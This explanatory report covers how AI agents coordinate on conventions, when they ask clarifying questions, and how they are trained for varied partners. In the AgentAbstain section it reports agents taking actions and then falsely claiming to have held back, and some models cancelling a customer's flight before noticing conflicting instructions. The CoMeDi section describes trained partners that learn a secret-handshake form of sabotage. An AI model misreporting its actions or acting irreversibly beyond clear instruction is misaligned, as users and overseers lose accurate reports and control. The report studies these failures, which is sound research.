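In Cat and Dog, text agents from different models averaged well below the 5 points that Alice can secure by removing the wall. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice. It noted that neither lamp code was better, but to avoid the 5-point penalty, it reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light is a warning and so must mean a dog. It never considered declining to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

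Gemini 3 Pro used the same code every time, so it did well with copies of itself. Other models were less consistent. In 100 repeats of the opening position, Grok 4.1 Fast turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess from the lamp.

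The researchers then told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a settled idea of the natural code could then earn 10 points. Instead, GPT-5.2 began turning the lamp on for both animals and removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B also became less cautious, removing the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog. The models acted as if they had a natural code to share with a copy, but most had none.

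Code agents had similar trouble. The table gives average scores for programs by five models.

| Game | Safe plan | One program plays both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten-round game | 50 | 96 | 76 | 25 |
| Card game with one best code | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Card game with two equal codes | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

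The ten-round result is surprisingly poor, given that ten rounds leave plenty of time to learn a partner's code. Many programs instead fixed their code in advance. Grok 4.1 Fast's program matched the shapes and levers in the order the rules listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro's matched them alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. Neither program learned from earlier rounds, so together they would guess wrong ten times and lose 100 points. In DeepSeek V3.2's program, a square meant "same lever as last time".

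### When wording helps and when it competes with payoffs

Alphabetical order was a popular basis for codes, but the programs applied it differently. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit lamp meant a cat. Strict alphabetical order would put "off" first and produce the opposite code. Other programs reached that opposite code by treating off and on as 0 and 1. Translation can also reverse the order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

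Text agents were also sensitive to wording, even though the payoffs were the same in every version. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. When the rules were in German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point.

Wording can still help when it favours one code and the payoffs do not favour another. In the two card games, each player holds card 1 or 2 and chooses A, B or C. Both can choose B for a safe 8, or the first player can use A and C to show which card they hold. When both codes could earn 10, programs by different models nearly all treated A as card 1 and C as card 2, and averaged 9.5. In the original version, only the reverse code, with A for 2 and C for 1, always earns 10. Some programs derived this code from the payoffs and others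 kept to alphabetical order, so the average across models fell to 6.5, below the safe 8.

Hayler and colleagues tested models in a coordination game where one lever paid 1.01 and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the highest payoff. Either rule would have worked if every model had followed it. The extra 0.01 hardly matters as a reward, but it gives the agents a second plausible way to choose. If the arrow lever pays 1, an agent should choose it whenever the partner is more than about 50.2 per cent likely to do so.

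### Newer models and more reasoning

Many language models can reason at length before answering, and developers can adjust how much they reason. The study's appendix reports how often three newer models removed the wall as Alice at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
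| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made all three more cautious, especially Claude Opus 5. But even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more capable overall than the older GPT-5.2, removed the wall far less often. Among smaller models, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores also fell, but by less than the margin of error. Longer reasoning can lead an agent to notice that a code is arbitrary, or to find a more convincing argument for using it. Hayler and colleagues found that the smaller models more often invented a shared convention when they reasoned longer.

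### A short text of shared principles

Other-Play and off-belief learning give developers a common training rule. Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It is a short text of coordination principles that every developer adds to their agent's instructions.

Under the hand-written version, an agent must check each move before making it, and should reject the move if it relies on a signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, or on a division of roles that the players could swap. According to the text, most moves rely on some convention, and the agent must judge whether that convention is arbitrary or essential.

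The researchers tested this text in all nine games, pairing each text agent with a copy of itself. They counted a game as a failure if the score was at or below a set threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog or 49.5 in the ten-round games.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast alone | Grok 4.1 Fast with text | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round game | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
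| Ten-round game with buttons | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Card game with one best code | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Card game with two equal codes | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Payoff grid | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Repeated levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts overstate the text's usefulness because they include both ten-round games, where average scores dropped sharply. Without the text, the agents usually formed a code as they played, and in the simpler ten-round game Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the text, both revealed the answer every time and scored exactly 50. GPT-5.2's average score did not clearly rise in any game.

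In Brittle Bridge, the text made Grok 4.1 Fast fail more often but less severely. Pairs more often waited for each other to cross, but the bridge stopped collapsing, which raised the model's average score from −150 to −16.

The clearest benefit was in Cat and Dog when different models played together. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination and ran five games for each. The average score rose from 3.3 without help to 4.3 when the instructions included worked examples of good coordination in three other games. With the hand-written text, every pair scored 5 in every game. Code agents also improved in Cat and Dog, from −0.5 to 4.5 across models, and in the game with the red arrow, but gained little elsewhere.

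The researchers also ran an automated search for a better text, starting with five short candidates. At each of 20 steps, GPT-5.4 altered one of them, for example by adding or rewording a point. A critic program revised Grok 4.1 Fast's programs to comply with the new text, and the revised programs played one another in either Cat and Dog or Brittle Bridge. If they scored higher than programs revised under the old text, the new text went on to a larger test in both games. The search discarded any text if another scored at least as well in both games and better in at least one.

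The resulting text is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It recommends actions that would be reasonable under several plausible interpretations the partner might make, and discourages actions that work only if the partner infers one particular unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better as a text agent with this text than with the hand-written one. Pairs of programs written by different models improved modestly. Neither text raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

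A better text would have to distinguish a single meeting from a long interaction. Hayler and colleagues have not yet found a text that lets new conventions form without bringing back the original failures.

### A convention learned in training

An agent may also have learned a real convention that its partner does not follow. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule to pull over to the left. The two models then had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind on a two-lane road.

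The specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 per cent), while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5 per cent). The researchers built the clash into the experiment, so the failure rate does not predict what would happen on a real road. But the models without the extra training evidently shared a default that worked, and training each one to follow a correct local rule removed that default.

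Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communicating would take too many resources. Even when agents have time to talk, they still have to realise that they need to agree on a convention.

### Agents that can talk but do not settle their terms

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on small mazes. They first gave a model two partial maps that together showed the whole maze, and had it find a route alone. They then gave each map to a separate copy of the model. The two copies could write whatever they liked but had to agree on every move. Almost all the models did worse in pairs, including many that solved the mazes almost perfectly alone.

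In one failure, one copy of Grok-3 wrote the row first in its coordinates, while another copy read the column first. The convention was arbitrary, since either order would have worked if both agents had used it. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) were the same in both systems, so the agents' first messages gave no sign of a problem. But the cell that one agent called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other, and a path on one map could be a wall on the other.

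The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 usually began by defining its coordinates, giving its starting position and asking for the missing parts of the map. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained its map symbols but did not propose a coordinate system. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, the pair averaged 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went second, it partly copied its partner's looser style and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

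Davidson and colleagues then had o3 send only the opening message before a weaker model replaced it. This substantially improved the results of two weaker models. o3 helped less the later it joined a conversation between weaker models. Agreeing on terms at the start is easier than sorting out a conversation in which the same words have meant different things.

The prompt may have widened the gap, because it included a warning that the game was timed for a leaderboard and an instruction to hurry. Models working alone received the same warning, but only pairs had to use messages to agree on terms. Pairs of GPT-5 lost almost nothing, even in larger mazes where other strong models did much worse, so the gap is not inevitable.

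### Language models playing Hanabi

Players of the card game Hanabi cannot discuss what their hints mean. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on the game in teams of two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The higher model scores came when the researchers supplied a list of what each player could deduce about their cards. The four models tested with their own notes instead scored 1 to 4 points lower.

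Most of these teams were copies of one model. The researchers also put one Grok-3-mini in teams of o4-mini agents, with every agent keeping its own notes. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Even in five-player teams, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

Ordinary self-play agents, by contrast, can lose most of their Hanabi score when paired with a separately trained partner. But the language models had fewer points to lose, since their own teams scored much lower to begin with. Ramesh and colleagues also let a team that lost all its lives keep its points instead of scoring zero, so a misunderstood hint lowered the score less. They tested only one pair of models in this way and describe the evidence as preliminary.

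Hayler and colleagues used the zero-score rule in their smaller Hanabi, which has a maximum score of nine and only one life. Text agents from different models scored well below the 7.7 points that agents trained by reinforcement learning can reach. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted at all of GPT-5.2's 1s to point out a new 1 that GPT-5.2 could play. The hint also covered an older 1 that matched a card already on the table. GPT-5.2 assumed that a good partner never hints at useless cards, a common convention among human players, so it played the older card, which ended the game with no points.

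### What AI pairs reveal about human partners

GPT-5.2 might not have made its mistake in that game with an experienced human partner, who would probably have followed the same convention. Similarly, when two models in Cat and Dog disagree about what a lamp means, at least one of their codes is not universal, but the disagreement doesn't show which code people would use. If four people in five took a lit lamp to mean "dog", an agent using that code with a person would average 6 points, more than it would get by removing the wall.

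Successful coordination between language models is also hard to interpret, because the models may share habits that people do not have. They learn from overlapping collections of text and often receive similar further training. Programs that sort labels alphabetically, for example, can coordinate with one another, but a person looking at the same labels may never think of sorting them.

The best evidence of a human-like convention comes from the card game Hint-Guess. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. The natural choice is a matching card or, failing that, a similar one. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, but the partner can work out the target because a different hint would have suited every other card better. Hayler and colleagues found that text agents gave the hint a person would give in every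 simpler case and in 94 per cent of the hardest ones. The agents scored about as high with one another as human pairs did.

Code agents did poorly at the same game. GPT-5.4's program sorted both hands and matched cards by their position in the list, which works perfectly with a copy of the program but would make little sense to a person. Even text agents sometimes relied on such codes. In one game, the agent giving the hint showed a card identical to the target, but its partner chose a different card because the partner had devised a more elaborate code. Hayler and colleagues think people would be unlikely to make that mistake.

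A human partner will not have read the shared text of principles either. This matters little in Cat and Dog, where removing the wall works anyway, but in Brittle Bridge an agent that waits out of caution still needs someone else to go first.

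## Asking a person instead of assuming

An agent that probes has to infer a convention from its partner's reaction, but if the partner can talk, the agent can ask directly. An agent that asks "Do you write the day or the month first?" can learn in seconds what it might otherwise learn only from a mistake. But every question takes up the person's time, and if the agent asks too many, the person might as well do the task themselves.

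### When a question is worth the interruption

The agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting. Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess wastes *L* minutes and a question costs *c* minutes. If the person is sure to give the right answer, asking saves (1 − *p*)*L* minutes on average, so the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

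A hypothetical coding agent has just joined a software team. It has to name a branch (a separate line of work on the code) and does not know whether the team would write "feature/login" or "login-feature". It also has to import appointments from a file in which 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March. Asking a colleague takes 3 minutes, including the time the colleague needs to get back to their own work.

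| Decision | Confidence in best guess | Time lost if wrong | Average loss from guessing | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the branch | 60% | 1 minute | 0.4 minutes | No |
| Import the dates and keep the original file | 90% | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| Send 400 customers letters with the dates | 90% | 600 minutes | 60 minutes | Yes |

The agent is equally unsure about the dates in the last two rows, but it can undo the import and cannot recall the letters. To act without asking, it needs to be 85 per cent sure for the import and 99.5 per cent sure for the letters. It should import the dates, get on with other work, and ask before sending any letters.

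The agent should also look for evidence in the data it already has before it asks. A date such as 25/04/2026 must put the day first, because there is no 25th month, and about 60 per cent of the days in a year show the order in this way. If a file contains ten unrelated dates in one format, the chance that none of them shows the order is about 1 in 11,000. The agent would need to ask only if the file were very short or the dates were all early in the month, as they might be for rent payments.

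An agent can use one answer about a convention many times. If it will create ten branches and nobody will correct it, guessing loses 4 minutes on average, so a 3-minute question is worthwhile. If a colleague would correct the first wrong name, the average loss is still only 0.4 minutes, so the question isn't worthwhile on its own. But if the agent is already asking about the dates, and adding the branch name takes another 15 seconds, it should ask about both.

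### What current models do

Language models often answer an ambiguous question without mentioning the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

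These figures overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. The instruction to answer may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on tasks in which they can act, using 263 pairs of tasks set in 42 simulated workplaces and services. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change, which determines whether the agent should go ahead or hold back. It should hold back if, for example, a detail is missing, two instructions conflict or a tool has failed. To pass that version, the agent must refuse or ask for clarification without first taking the action in question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that acts at random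 gets at most a quarter.

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score but got only a third of the pairs right when the requested action was ambiguous. Since a refusal counts the same as a question, the scores do not show how often the models asked or whether their questions were good.

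The agents did not follow the rule about irreversible actions either. Liu and colleagues found that they declined to proceed in 63 per cent of cases where acting would have changed something, such as by sending an email, and in 62 per cent of cases where they only had to report information. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 18 per cent of tasks where they should have held back, agents stopped without explaining why, so the user would not have known to supply anything. In another 2.6 per cent, agents took the action and then claimed to have held back.

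### What happens when a model asks more

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 did better when told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. The model had to answer general-knowledge questions (AmbigQA), write database queries (Ambrosia) and draw charts (nvBench 2.0). A request for "senior" employees, for example, might refer to age, rank or length of service.

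A simulated user had a short list of preferences that together picked out one meaning. If the model asked about one of them, the user revealed it. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgement. If the model gave an answer that violated a preference, the user corrected it, and the conversation continued for up to ten turns.

The table shows how GPT-5.4 performs with no special instructions, with the instruction to ask, and with a longer set of instructions called DisPO. The figures for wrong assumptions and repeated questions are averages per conversation. The figure for irrelevant questions is a weighted average that counts them more heavily once the user has revealed more. A clean conversation has none of these three faults.

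| Task and instructions | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, none | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| AmbigQA, ask | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| AmbigQA, DisPO | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Ambrosia, none | 66.2% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
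| Ambrosia, ask | 61.7% | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Ambrosia, DisPO | 68.7% | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| nvBench 2.0, none | 69.5% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| nvBench 2.0, ask | 70.1% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| nvBench 2.0, DisPO | 69.3% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask the user made conversations longer on all three tasks and lowered accuracy on two. It reduced wrong assumptions, but the model often asked again about things the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had understood correctly. On the third task, which involved charts, accuracy rose slightly and clean conversations became more common. The columns of a table limit what a chart request can mean, so there are fewer irrelevant questions to ask. Many questions about conventions also have only a few possible answers.

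Dutta and colleagues wrote the DisPO instructions using an automated review of 600 conversations, half with no special instructions and half with the instruction to ask. The review looked for recurring mistakes and revised the instructions to prevent them. DisPO produced the largest number of clean conversations on every task, although the 600 conversations used questions from the same three collections as the test.

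The test penalizes wrong guesses only lightly. A wrong assumption usually adds one more turn, because the user corrects it and nothing irreversible has happened. If each wrong assumption had resulted in a letter to 400 customers, the extra questions might have been well worth asking.

### Rewarding questions that help

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents a method called CIGAsk. In one example, someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that asks "Which period are you asking about?" learns that the user means the end of 2019 and gives the right figure, while one that asks for "more context" only gets the request repeated and then gives a wrong figure.

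During training, the model talks to a simulated user who knows what the request means. Its reward has three parts:

1. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its wording matches the correct answer.
2. Each clarifying question earns a reward based on how much the user's reply helps. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer *y*\* with the reply and without it. The gain is log P(*y*\* | conversation with the reply) − log P(*y*\* | conversation without it). The program caps very large gains and losses, then multiplies the result by 0.3.
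3. The model earns 0.3 for asking at least one question when the request is ambiguous and loses 0.3 for asking none. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking.

Suppose the reply about the period raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 80 per cent. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, so the question scores 0.42. If the reply only repeats the request, the probability doesn't change and the question scores zero.

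| Response to the ambiguous request | Final answer | Usefulness of question | Asking or not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.72 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks for "more context", then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The model tries each request five times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The program rescales the reward for each question separately from the rest, so a good question can still get credit even if the final answer is wrong.

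The researchers then removed parts of the reward to see what each one did. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 financial questions. The answer score, from 0 to 1, is the average match with the correct answer.

| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| No reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
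| No reward or penalty for asking | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The model with the full reward still asks many unnecessary questions. Only about 16 per cent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so in 1,000 requests the model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. A developer who expected each interruption to burden the user heavily would want a larger penalty for asking about clear requests.

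Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward to train a separate small model that decides after each of an agent's tool calls whether to ask the user a question. Their simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions, so the model cannot earn a reward with vague ones. With five different agents, the small model raised the success rate by an average of 3.7 per cent and added 0.3 steps per task. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model judged good, the success rate rose on the shop tasks used for training but fell from 14.3 to 8.0 per cent on unfamiliar airline tasks. Because the small model asks only after a tool call, it may ask too late if the call did something irreversible.

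### Separating a vague request from a hard task

An agent that reports only one level of confidence cannot show why it is unsure. It may have a clear request but many similar products to choose from, or it may not know what colour of shirt the user wants. Only the second problem calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The method needs no training, only a longer prompt. At each step, the agent:

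1. reasons about the task;
2. rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and explains the rating;
3. asks the user if the rating is at least 0.5, and otherwise chooses an action;
4. rates its confidence that the action will help, and explains that too.

The agent keeps all these ratings and explanations in its record of the task, so it can refer to them later.

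Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and simulated housework, after removing details from half of the tasks. The agents' decisions about when to ask were graded by F1 score, which is high only if an agent asks in most of the incomplete tasks and few of the complete ones. The two ratings raised this score by about 0.28 on average compared with a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating, but the average was still only 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for housework. GPT-5.1 asked in just 10 per cent of the incomplete shopping tasks.

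Across these tests and three others, agents with one rating completed 28.6 per cent of tasks and those with two completed 27.0 per cent. In some failures, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

The method also treats every missing detail alike. One of the incomplete tasks is to "put a mug somewhere", but a person who said that might be happy with any shelf. The threshold is 0.5 whether the agent is about to move a mug or throw it away. A developer could lower it before irreversible actions, as the rule for the coding agent would require.

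### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's main document on how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) advises limiting the impact of a model's mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. Under this approach, the coding agent could choose a branch name and say it was a guess, but it would have to be much more careful about the letters. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified what a model should do when a request rests on a false or unsupported premise.

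*Claude's Constitution* describes Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it final authority over the company's other guidance, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A team could use such instructions to state its date format and branch names, so that the agent never has to ask about them.

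Published intentions for a model are weak evidence of what it will do. In AgentAbstain tasks where the agent should not have changed anything, 10 per cent of GPT-5.1's runs and 9 per cent of GPT-5.2's ended with the model claiming to have held back after it had acted.

### When many agents ask at once

Asking a person can cause delays when many agents ask at once. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic lights, and that some of Waymo's self-driving taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed responses, which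 in some cases added to the congestion. The cars still got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But a power cut makes many cars unsure at once. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute. The team keeps up if 15 arrive each minute, but if 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 30 minutes. The delay from asking, *c*, has then gone from seconds to 30 minutes, and a stationary car also holds up everyone behind it.

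Waymo's remedy was to give all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That information could replace many separate requests. A company with many coding agents could likewise record each team's date format once and share it with all the agents.

### Asking about a convention

Most of the ambiguity in these studies comes from missing facts or goals, such as which year, which film or which shirt. The person who made the request usually knows the answer. People may find it harder to describe a convention, because they can follow one without ever putting it into words. Someone who always circles the kitchen clockwise may not have noticed doing so, and may say they go whichever way is shorter.

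A general answer can also fit more than one rule, as in Lewis's example of dropped telephone calls. If Ben says that Ann rings back, the agent still doesn't know who should ring back when Ben made the call. It would do better to ask about the next case: "If you ring Ann today and the line drops, who should ring back?" In the kitchen, it could point and ask, "Shall I go round this way?"

The agent should treat the person's answer as evidence that may be wrong, and keep watching what they do. Suppose the agent considers clockwise and anticlockwise habits equally likely, and people describe their own habit correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the person says "clockwise", the agent should be 80 per cent sure that this is their habit. Suppose it then sees them set off clockwise. People with a clockwise habit do this on 80 per cent of trips and people with an anticlockwise habit on 30 per cent,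 so the agent should now be 91 per cent sure.

An unreliable answer may not be worth asking for. If the coding agent is already 90 per cent sure that the day comes first, and a colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time says the month does, the agent should still be 69 per cent sure that the day comes first. If it has to choose one format, it will make the same choice whatever the colleague says. It should ask someone more reliable, or look for a date such as 25/04.

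The training methods do not yet prepare agents for such people. Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk with a simulated user who always knew what the request meant and could answer accurately. They leave testing with people, whose answers are less reliable, to future work.

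## Training agents for partners with different conventions

An agent learns what to expect of people from its practice partners, which are nearly always programs. If they all follow one convention, training doesn't reward the agent for learning another. So researchers have tried many ways to make practice partners more varied or more like people.

### How self-play fails with people

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why it works less well in cooperative ones. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a move that earns the pair 8 points if the person does their part, but only 1, the worst possible result, if the person makes a mistake.

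In *Overcooked*, agents trained by self-play did much worse with a human proxy than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match a behavioural clone, a program trained to imitate people. An agent trained as a best response to such a clone did much better. In most kitchen layouts it needed some self-play first, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do all the cooking.

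Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained through self-play, one within a small population of agents, and one with the clone. The clone-trained agent had the highest average score in three kitchens, and in the rest it roughly tied with the better of the other two. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant. The researchers had left out 41 games, including some in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

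In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would circle in one particular direction during each part of the task. They kept colliding with a human partner until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

The clone may have helped because it acts more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposed its partner to more situations, not because it resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Later methods that use no human data have done well with people, which suggests that variety accounts for at least part of the benefit.

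### Varied partners, then a best response

In most of these later methods, the developer first creates a set of partners, then freezes them and trains a new agent to maximize its average score across the set. The agent is not told which partner it has in each game.

Suppose half the partners circle the kitchen clockwise and half anticlockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise does well in half its games, while one that watches the partner's first few steps and goes the same way does well in nearly all of them. Training therefore favours the second agent, even though nobody has rewarded it for recognising conventions.

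Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is one of the simplest methods. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting points. They saved a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. This gave them 96 partners with different levels of skill and potentially different conventions, without any extra training.

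They also tried leaving out the untrained and half-trained partners, and varying the partners' neural networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 time steps.

| Practice partners | With human proxy | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three skill levels (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
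| All three skill levels, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Adding less skilled versions of the same 32 agents more than doubled the score with the human proxy. Those versions add few new conventions, because an untrained agent hardly has one. Much of FCP's advantage therefore probably comes from learning to work with partners who are slow or make mistakes. People also stand still far more than fully trained agents do, and only an agent that has practised with inactive partners is prepared for that.

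In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with FCP had the highest average score, and people preferred FCP to every alternative, including an agent trained with a clone. FCP also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

Human data may still be useful despite the result of the comparison with the clone. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the practice clone, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16 games per kitchen.

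### Conventions that clash

In FCP, chance determines which conventions the training partners learn. If only one training run in a hundred produced a partner that circles anticlockwise, an agent trained with 32 partners would have a 72 per cent chance of never practising with one.

Rewarding partners for acting differently from one another does not always give them different conventions. Two cooks may walk to the same pot by different routes but divide the work in the same way, so either could replace the other without trouble. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method for training partners that score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. It trains partners one at a time and penalises each new one for scoring well with the earlier partner it works best with.

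This penalty alone can produce sabotage. The new partner can keep an old convention and add a secret test, which Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. For example, it might begin by putting a plate in an odd place. It cooperates if the other cook picks up the plate, as a copy of itself would, and stops working otherwise. The new partner loses almost nothing in self-play but scores very badly with every earlier partner, so it looks like a new convention. It is a poor practice partner because people do not stop cooking when someone ignores a plate.

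CoMeDi prevents this with a third kind of game, called mixed-play. For a random length of time, each player's moves come from a mixture of self-play and games with an earlier partner. The game then switches to ordinary self-play without warning to the new partner. The new partner can no longer conclude from a failed handshake that it is playing with an earlier partner, so if it responds with sabotage, it will often lose points it was supposed to earn.

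The new partner π_n learns by minimising

−*J*(π_n, π_n) + α*J*(π_n, π\*) − β*J*_M(π_n, π\*),

where *J* is the average score, π\* is the most compatible earlier partner and *J*_M is the score in the self-play part of mixed-play. The weight α sets how strongly the method discourages compatibility, and β sets how strongly it discourages sabotage.

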